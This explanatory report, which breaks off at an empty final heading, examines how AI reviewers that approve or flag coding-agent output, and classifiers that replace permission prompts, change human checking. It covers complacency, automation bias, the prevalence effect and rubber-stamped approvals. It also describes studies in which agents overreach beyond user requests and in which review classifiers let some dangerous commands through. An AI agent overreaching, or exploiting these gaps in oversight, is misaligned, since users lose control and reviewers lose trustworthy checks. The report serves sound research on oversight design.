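# Human complacency and triage when an AI reviewer approves or flags agent output

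## What an AI reviewer does between an agent and a person

An AI reviewer is a model that checks another AI system's output before a person does, or instead of a person. The output usually comes from an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line. The output may be a change to a program, a command the agent is about to run, or a document. The reviewer's verdict is either an approval or a flag that something may be wrong. Some reviewers add a confidence score, which is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 90% of the cases scored 90% turn out to be correct. A person then reads every output alongside its verdict, only the flagged outputs, or nothing.

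An AI reviewer is meant to reduce how much agent output a person has to read. Whether that is safe depends on how often the reviewer errs and on how its verdicts change the person's own checking. People tend to check less after an approval, and after enough false alarms they stop taking flags seriously. Researchers described both habits in control rooms and cockpits decades before there were AI agents.

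### From the agent to the person

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where a review step already existed. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the altered lines. A colleague reads it, comments, and accepts or rejects it. Coding agents now open pull requests too, and an AI reviewer can read them before a colleague does.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its own product reviews code. When a pull request opens, the system starts several agents that look for bugs in parallel. It then tries to verify each suspected bug to discard false positives, ranks the rest by severity, and posts one summary comment along with notes on particular lines. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Among pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% drew findings,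 with an average of 7.5 issues. Among those with fewer than 50 changed lines, 31% drew findings, with an average of 0.5 issues.

An AI reviewer may see the agent's description of the change or the results of other checking tools alongside the code, and some of that material may be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested AI code auditors on vulnerable and repaired functions, adding false notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. When the notes wrongly indicated that a safety check was present, detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly indicated a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. The study used short, isolated C and C++ functions, so the size of the effect in a full pull request is unknown. But an AI reviewer's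 approval can evidently repeat an earlier tool's mistake while looking like an independent judgment to the person who reads it.

Organisations adopt AI reviewers largely because reading agents' output has become the slow step. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reported the results of the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Anthropic reports a similar problem among its own engineers, whose code output per head tripled in a year, but it also sells a product to address it.

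Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found the same pressure but less evidence that AI review relieves it. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation between self-reports, and the most heavily loaded teams may be the ones that use AI review, so the tools could still be helping. But it is evidence against the idea that adding an AI reviewer is enough by itself to relieve the pressure.

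How much people still read is hard to establish. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, AI reviewers alone handled 59%, people alone 10%, and both together 31%, so a person left a recorded review on about 16% of the total. However, a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. Human-written pull requests often lacked a recorded review too. In repositories that had both kinds of author, 35% of human-written pull requests had none, against 29% of agent-written ones. The clearer difference was in who did the reviewing. People alone handled 25% of the reviewed human-written pull requests in those repositories and only 8% of the reviewed agent-written ones. Even when a person did comment, they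 may not have read the change closely. Across the full set of agent-written pull requests, 28% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, and the paper's human review category included remarks as slight as "thanks".

### A thousand changes

Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, and 50 of them are defective. The AI reviewer flags 40 of the defective changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones.

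| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Approved | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells show the possible outcomes of a verdict: a correct flag (40), a false alarm (95), a miss (10) and a correct approval (855). The base rate is the share of outputs that are defective before any review, here 5%. The miss rate is the share of defective outputs that the AI reviewer approves, 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. A miss that gets past every later check and takes effect is an escaped defect.

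The miss rate and the false-positive rate start from the true state of a change, which the person does not know. What the person has is a flag or an approval, and the useful question is how likely a defect is given that verdict. For flags the answer is the flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are defective: 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Among approvals the corresponding share is 10 out of 865, or 1.2%. Bayes' theorem gives both in general. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*:

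flag precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

defective share of approvals = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Flag precision depends heavily on the base rate of defects. If the agents improve until only 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective, the same AI reviewer flags 8 of those along with 99 sound changes, and flag precision falls to about 7%. The AI reviewer then looks much worse to the person working through its flags, even though its error rates on defective and sound changes haven't changed.

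In the original example, one in every 20 changes has a defect. The rate is about one in 3.4 among flagged changes and about one in 87 among approved changes. So it makes sense to read approved changes less closely than flagged ones, but it is hard to decide how much less closely.

The numbers in the table are invented, and few organisations could replace them with their own. Kerner reported that in the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects and 24% said they track no review metrics. Anthropic says that engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, which at face value would put precision far above 30%. But that figure counts individual findings rather than whole changes, leaves out wrong findings that engineers ignore without marking, and doesn't measure how many problems the reviewer misses.

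### Complacency, bias and the two kinds of trust

Complacency means checking less than the remaining risk warrants because of trust in an automated aid. A quick glance at an approved change is therefore not necessarily complacent. If the change has a 1.2% chance of a defect, a glance may be enough for a spelling correction in a help page but would be too little for a change to payment logic.

Automation bias is a related idea that covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, for instance by "repairing" one of the 95 sound changes because the AI reviewer flagged it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, for instance by reading one of the ten defects the AI reviewer missed and approving it.

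Both ideas grew out of work on industrial plants and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about process control, where a computer runs a plant and an operator watches for trouble. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it does the job well. Bainbridge thought this close to impossible. When a computer decides faster and on more dimensions than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring the operator to keep a log did not solve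 the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An engineer who faces 865 approvals is much like a control-room operator, except that the operator's display keeps changing whether or not anyone is looking, while the engineer can return to a pull request later. The half-hour figure therefore does not carry over, but the observation about systems that have run acceptably for a long time probably does, because it concerns what people come to expect.

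Parasuraman and Riley (1997) divided the problems people have with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to failures of monitoring. Disuse is neglecting an aid, commonly because of its false alarms. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, which is the problem shown in the arithmetic above. Abuse is introducing automation without regard for its effect on human performance, as designers and managers do when they leave people with whatever tasks remain.

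Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people are multitasking and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. By their account, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not eliminate it. This is discouraging for AI review, because a developer with a queue of pull requests and their own code to finish is working under the conditions that produce complacency, and telling them to be careful is easy but apparently does little to help.

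Trust in an AI reviewer also takes two forms. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), separated compliance, which is acting when a warning system gives a warning, from reliance, which is relaxing when it gives none. With an AI reviewer, compliance is the response to a flag and reliance is the response to an approval. Ideally, compliance would depend on flag precision, and reliance on the share of approvals that are sound, which is 98.8% in the example.

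People's reliance on an aid's "no threat" cues can depend on how accurate its "threat" cues are. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler showed 60 students blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether a 3 was among them. In some blocks, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared first. Students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were right, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues, however, left compliance with the red ones about the same.

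That would mean false alarms can reduce people's trust in an AI reviewer's approvals as well as its flags. A flag precision of 30% is far lower than any the students faced. But half of the students' images contained the target, and they learned the right answer after every trial. Someone who reviews code sees few defects and may never hear about the ones they missed.

### Advice, filter or final decision

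An organisation can choose how much power to give the verdict. When the verdict is advice, a person still decides on every output. Anthropic uses its AI reviewer this way, to comment on pull requests but not approve them. The security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project go further and require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues. In the example, treating the verdict as advice means that people read all 1,000 outputs, and it is the only one of these designs that gives them a chance to catch the ten misses.

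When the verdict is a filter, it determines which changes a person sees. The 135 flagged changes go to someone and the 865 approved ones go ahead. People read 86.5% fewer changes, but ten defects escape even if the person judges every flagged change perfectly. A filter also needs a way to hold back flagged output. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which enforces the decision. This matters most for commands, because flagging a deletion is of little use if the deletion has already run.

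When the AI reviewer's verdict is the final decision, no person reads the flagged outputs either. They go back to the agent for repair, or the system drops them. The ten missed defects pass just as they would with a filter, since nobody reads approved changes in either design. But defects the reviewer caught can now pass too. If the agent returned all 40 unrepaired, and the reviewer judged them afresh with the same miss rate, another eight would pass. Some companies accept this kind of risk for all their work. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM to its agents that people must not review the code. Others accept it for part of their work. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review.

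The digit experiment provides an argument for leaving people out, because the students with cues did worse than they would have done by obeying the cue every time. But the cues in that experiment were good and the images very poor, and a developer who knows the codebase brings information that the AI reviewer may lack. Responsibility is also unsettled. Asked in the LeadDev survey about a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents held the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

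An organisation's written policy may not match how its review works in practice. If people are supposed to read everything but skim whatever the AI reviewer has approved, its advice has become a filter without anyone deciding that it should. The LeadDev figures are consistent with this. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests.

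## How an AI approval changes what people check

People can read approved changes less closely, but how much less should depend on how much effort reading takes and how much harm a missed defect would do. In practice, they may cut back more than the lower risk justifies, possibly without noticing.

### When an approved change is worth reading

A careful read is worth its cost only if

(chance of a defect) × (chance that the reader finds it) × (loss if it escapes) > cost of the read

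The loss from an escaped defect and the effort of reading a change have to be measured in the same unit, such as hours of work. Suppose a read takes 20 minutes and finds 70% of defects. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 changes, or 5%, were defective before any review. Reading a change is then worthwhile only if an escaped defect would lead to a loss of more than about 9.5 hours, which is 20 minutes divided by 0.05 × 0.7. Among the 865 changes that the AI reviewer approved, ten were defective, so the threshold rises to about 41 hours. Among the 135 flagged changes, it falls to about 1.6 hours.

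With these numbers, an engineer should read an unreviewed change if a defect could take more than a day or so of work to fix, but should read an approved change only if a defect could take about a working week or more. Complacency is checking less than this. For example, if a defect in payment logic would take 200 hours to fix, a 20-minute read of the approved change saves about 1.6 hours on average, so skipping it is complacent. Skipping the read would be sensible if the defect would take only ten hours to fix, because the read would then save about five minutes on average.

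People can also skim a change instead of skipping it. If a five-minute skim finds 30% of defects, then under the rule, skimming an approved change is the best choice when the loss is between about 24 and 54 hours. Above that, a full read is better.

Few organisations have the figures to apply the rule precisely. The 70% is also doubtful for approved changes, since the defects an AI reviewer misses may be hard for people to find too. And the person who spends the 20 minutes often doesn't bear the loss. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that over-reliance on AI often reflects a rational trade-off. An engineer with a long queue may have good reason to rely on the AI's approval even when doing so is bad for their employer.

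### Attention follows the AI's comments

People tend to look at the lines an AI reviewer comments on. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied this with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers took six small programs, each written in both Java and Python, and planted 48 defects, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

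In the first condition, developers reviewed the code unaided. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developers it was generated automatically, because they wanted to see what people would do with a near-perfect tool.

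| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had raised, yet they found no more of the planted defects than developers working alone. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted defects on average, so the developers added very little. If they had kept those and found half of the rest, the same share developers found when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is rough, because it mixes a mean with a median and the defects GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. But the developers also seem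 to have searched less widely, judging by the lines they commented on.

A single review covered about as many lines with AI help as without it. But unaided developers commented on different parts of the same program from one another, while those who started from the same automatic review mostly stayed near its comments. So a second human reviewer probably adds less when both people have read the same AI review first.

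The extra problems in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted defects an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional findings 1.6. The defects GPT-4 missed included a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

The automatic reviews also didn't save time. Reviewers took longer with them, even with the complete review, though the differences in the table are not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to reviewers having to read each comment and check it against the code.

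GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The longest program had only 528 lines, and the researchers warned that the sample might be too small. A current AI reviewer would find more of the planted defects, so the total would probably rise too. But people's attention may well still narrow, since it also narrowed with the complete review.

Developers may prefer help that steers them. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues built a review assistant with two modes at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One opened with an AI summary and a list of possible concerns. The other gave no output until the developer asked a question, partly to avoid the steering that Tufano and colleagues had found. The ten developers who tried both mostly preferred the AI-led mode, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers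 collected opinions but did not measure how many defects people found, so this preference is not evidence that the AI-led mode worked better.

An AI review can usefully steer what people check. One respondent to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) runs an AI model first to catch common problems, so that human review can concentrate on design and architecture. That is a good division of labour if people move their attention to what the AI covers poorly, but the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews mostly did not.

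### Problems the AI passes over

Most of the evidence on what people do when an AI misses something comes from radiology, where researchers can establish which images contain cancer and test the same reader with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious regions with a score. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

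The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, the rate of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane treats this as the explanation for the fall in detection and writes that the visual search "itself contracted". But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided that it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If developers behave the same way, making them spend longer on approved changes would do little good, since they would already have seen the defect and dismissed it.

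A person can also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong judgment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the residents still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

In mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested deliberately wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

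| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm from bad advice because the baseline is good advice, which presumably raised the scores in the first column, rather than no advice. The AI was also wrong far more often than a usable product would be. Still, a 30% error rate over 40 cases should have given readers some reason to doubt the AI, but many kept following its suggestions.

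### When defects become rare

An AI reviewer also makes defects rarer among the changes it approves, and people are worse at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that imitated baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

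The prevalence effect is a closer match to code review than the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described. Unlike that limit, it applies to images that stay in view until the reader chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

Researchers have offered more than one explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some tasks people fall into a habit of answering "absent", which makes them answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Neither explanation requires trust in AI, so a person who received only approved changes could miss more defects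 because defects were rare, even if they had never been told about the AI reviewer.

In the example, about 30% of flagged changes and 1.2% of approved ones are defective, close to the highest and lowest rates in Wolfe's experiment. If the agents improve until only ten of the 1,000 changes are defective, two of the 893 approved changes are, or about 0.2%. A careful read may also find fewer than the assumed 70% of defects when they are rare. If it finds 40% of those in approved changes, the break-even loss rises from 41 hours to about 72. Some people would then be right to give up the careful read, even though defects would remain in the approved changes.

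It is less clear how people respond when flagged and approved changes arrive in the same queue, since the overall share of defects is then still 5%. They might treat the approved changes as a separate, safer group or respond to the queue as a whole. Wolfe raised a similar question about AI in breast screening in comments published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Wolfe calculated that if AI cleared half the cases from a population where 0.4% have cancer, prevalence in the remainder would only double to 0.8%, and wondered whether radiologists would behave as if it were much higher. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* likewise warns that sorting cases by risk may lead radiologists to unconsciously shift their threshold for calling something abnormal.

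None of these experiments used code. Finding a weapon in a picture of a bag takes seconds, while finding a logic error means working out what a program does. The prevalence effect may be weaker for developers who trace the code step by step than for those who scan a change for anything that looks odd.

### What a bare approval does

There is little evidence on bare approvals, where a person sees a favourable verdict and nothing else. The closest test is a small study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with a label of "Normal" or "Abnormal" that they thought came from an AI program. The experimenter also read each label aloud. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The researchers chose the labels themselves, and labelled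 four of the cancers "Normal" and eight of the healthy X-rays "Abnormal".

Without AI, the radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the false "Normal" label, they missed them between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. The AI-assisted miss rate was lowest when the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on those X-rays and left them more for the others. If so, more specific flags could help people check approvals better.

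By the break-even rule, the X-rays labelled "Normal" were well worth a careful read. Four of the 41 showed cancer, or about 10%, the radiologists could find nearly all of those cancers when they read unaided, and the loss from a missed lung cancer is enormous. The extra misses are therefore hard to justify as a rational saving of effort. The sample is tiny, however. Five radiologists and four such cancers give 20 readings per condition, and the estimate of 33.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 21.5% to 46.9%. The paper also cites an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with a similar result. When a computer aid missed a cancer, 21% of readers with the aid caught it, against 46% of a separate group without it.

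Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to isolating the verdict's effect. They asked people to judge whether sentences from AI answers were accurate, and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. Their main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with the AI's reasoning and evidence did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw it with a confidence score also did significantly worse. People who saw only the verdict did worse too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

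The reasons attached to an approval may do more harm than the approval itself, because they make a wrong verdict more persuasive. The group that saw only search results and quoted evidence did best. When the AI was right, they got 79.3% right, against 71.3% for people without help, and they did no worse when it was wrong. But each version had only about 72 participants, and the verdicts included "inaccurate" as well as "accurate", so the result does not establish that a bare approval is harmless. Participants were also warned that the AI might be wrong, and some gave its verdict too little weight, since no form of help raised their accuracy to 100% when the verdict was correct.

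An AI answer with no measure of uncertainty also gives people little help in deciding what to check. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw such answers did not check wrong ones significantly more than right ones. When each answer came with an uncertainty estimate, people reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. People who see many identical approvals probably have as little to guide them, and would be hardly more likely to check defective output than sound output.

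Two other experiments measured how often people catch an AI checker's mistakes. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic checker that labelled claims in data-driven articles as verified or misleading. The checker recognised 12 of 29 misleading claims and labelled most of the others as verified. Participants, who could use the checker and other tools, recognised 15. No group worked unaided, so the experiment can't show whether the checker made participants miss claims or the claims were just hard to recognise. *EduPanel* (2026) explicitly asked experts to check an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

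*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is evidence against the idea that people defer to an approval simply because it comes from an AI. Its 385 participants each reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was correct, and whether its label attributed it to a person or an AI. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. The study tested proposed revisions rather than verdicts, and failing to find an effect does not prove there isn't one. But the result suggests that organisations should worry most about approvals of complicated changes, which take the most effort to check, whether the approval comes from a person or an AI.

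### Results in the other direction

People sometimes check more accurately with AI. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. Overall accuracy was higher with AI, although neither sensitivity nor specificity differed clearly on its own. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on regions that contained real lesions and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less time on the rest of the breast. Gommers thinks low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases.

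Tufano and colleagues saw the same narrowing of attention, but here the result was better. Pesapane cites another favourable study, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

These results are compatible with the harmful ones. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers, and the fall to 39% applies only to those 14. In the same experiment, readers got better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, and the share of those healthy cases that they correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39%.

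The example of 1,000 changes shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose that people read every change and would find 70% of defects unaided, and that an approval cuts this to about 38%, the same proportional drop as in the mammography study. They would then find about four of the ten defects that the AI reviewer missed instead of seven, so three more would escape. But unaided they would also have overlooked 12 of the 40 defects that the AI reviewer flagged. If the flags lead them to find at least four of those 12, fewer defects escape overall. People working with an AI reviewer can therefore find more defects than people alone, even if its approvals make them worse at catching its mistakes. However, counting defects may overstate the benefit if the ones that the AI reviewer misses are the most serious.

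Field data from GitHub also show no simple drop in checking. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with maintainers who had not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments per pull request. The extra comments may not reflect closer reading, because an AI reviewer adds its own comments, which people then have to deal with.

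The speed of merging is more informative. At any given moment, human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged than those it had not, while reviewed pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to be merged than unreviewed ones. If an AI review led maintainers to accept changes without checking them closely, both kinds should have merged faster. However, most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, and maintainers may have sent Copilot the changes that already worried them. Xu and colleagues measured merging but not escaped defects, so human-written changes could have merged faster because the code was better or because maintainers checked it less.

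## How repeated approvals become routine

In the experiments so far, the people who worked without an AI's help were mostly fresh. Someone who supervises coding agents all day approves one request after another, nearly all of them harmless, and may check less carefully over time even without an AI reviewer. Psychologists call this declining response to a repeated prompt habituation. It matters for judging AI reviewers because the realistic alternative to an AI verdict may be a tired person clicking "approve" without reading carefully.

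### Fifty prompts into a session

Permission prompts produce the most repetitive approvals. Before a coding agent runs a command, such as one that deletes a folder, it asks the user to allow or refuse it. In the basic version, the user decides without a verdict from an AI reviewer.

Anthropic tested how well people handle permission prompts before it made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester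 approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements in each direction, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
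| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading probably reaches the fiftieth prompt more often than someone who reads each one, which could account for part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each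 group. Repetition within the session can't be the whole problem, since people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

The setting may explain some of that. The testers had no project to lose, and approving without reading is sensible when a mistake has no consequences for you. People may well be more careful with their own production database. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and the comparison contains only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does report few false alarms on the company's internal traffic, but it describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the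 classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

How good an AI reviewer looks depends heavily on which kind of person it replaces. In the example of 1,000 changes, the AI reviewer missed ten of the 50 defects. A person who read everything and found 70% of defects would miss 15, while one who found 13.6% would miss about 43. The last figure is only an illustration, because code changes are not shell commands, but the two people differ by about 28 defects, and making the AI reviewer perfect would catch only ten more.

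### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because if one command in 100 were harmful, a user with perfect judgment would still approve 99%. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve.

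The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people are willing to refuse an agent when the question seems worth answering. But people may reject a plan because they disagree with its taste or approach, or just to ask for a revision, so the same rate would be far too high for routine commands. The contrast between plans and commands suggests that people might pay more attention if they approved larger units of work, but it doesn't show that they would find more of the dangerous ones.

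Many users have stopped answering some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. A rule written out of impatience stays in force after the impatience has passed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn tool designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

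Writing the rules in advance may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They report that participants who wrote their own policies blocked less of this overreach than those who approved each action or left approvals to an AI model. Participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

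Some bad approvals result from missing information rather than habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a fully alert user could make this mistake. Missing information doesn't explain the mistakes Anthropic's testers made, if their commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says.

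Even developers who review their agents' code carefully often approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's habits got worse. But it gives little reason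 to expect that warning people about dangerous commands would fix the problem.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic usage data in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. On a more favourable reading, they may have replaced a check they found useless with the more effective one of watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same data, describes the rise in interventions as small.

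### Four hundred reviewers

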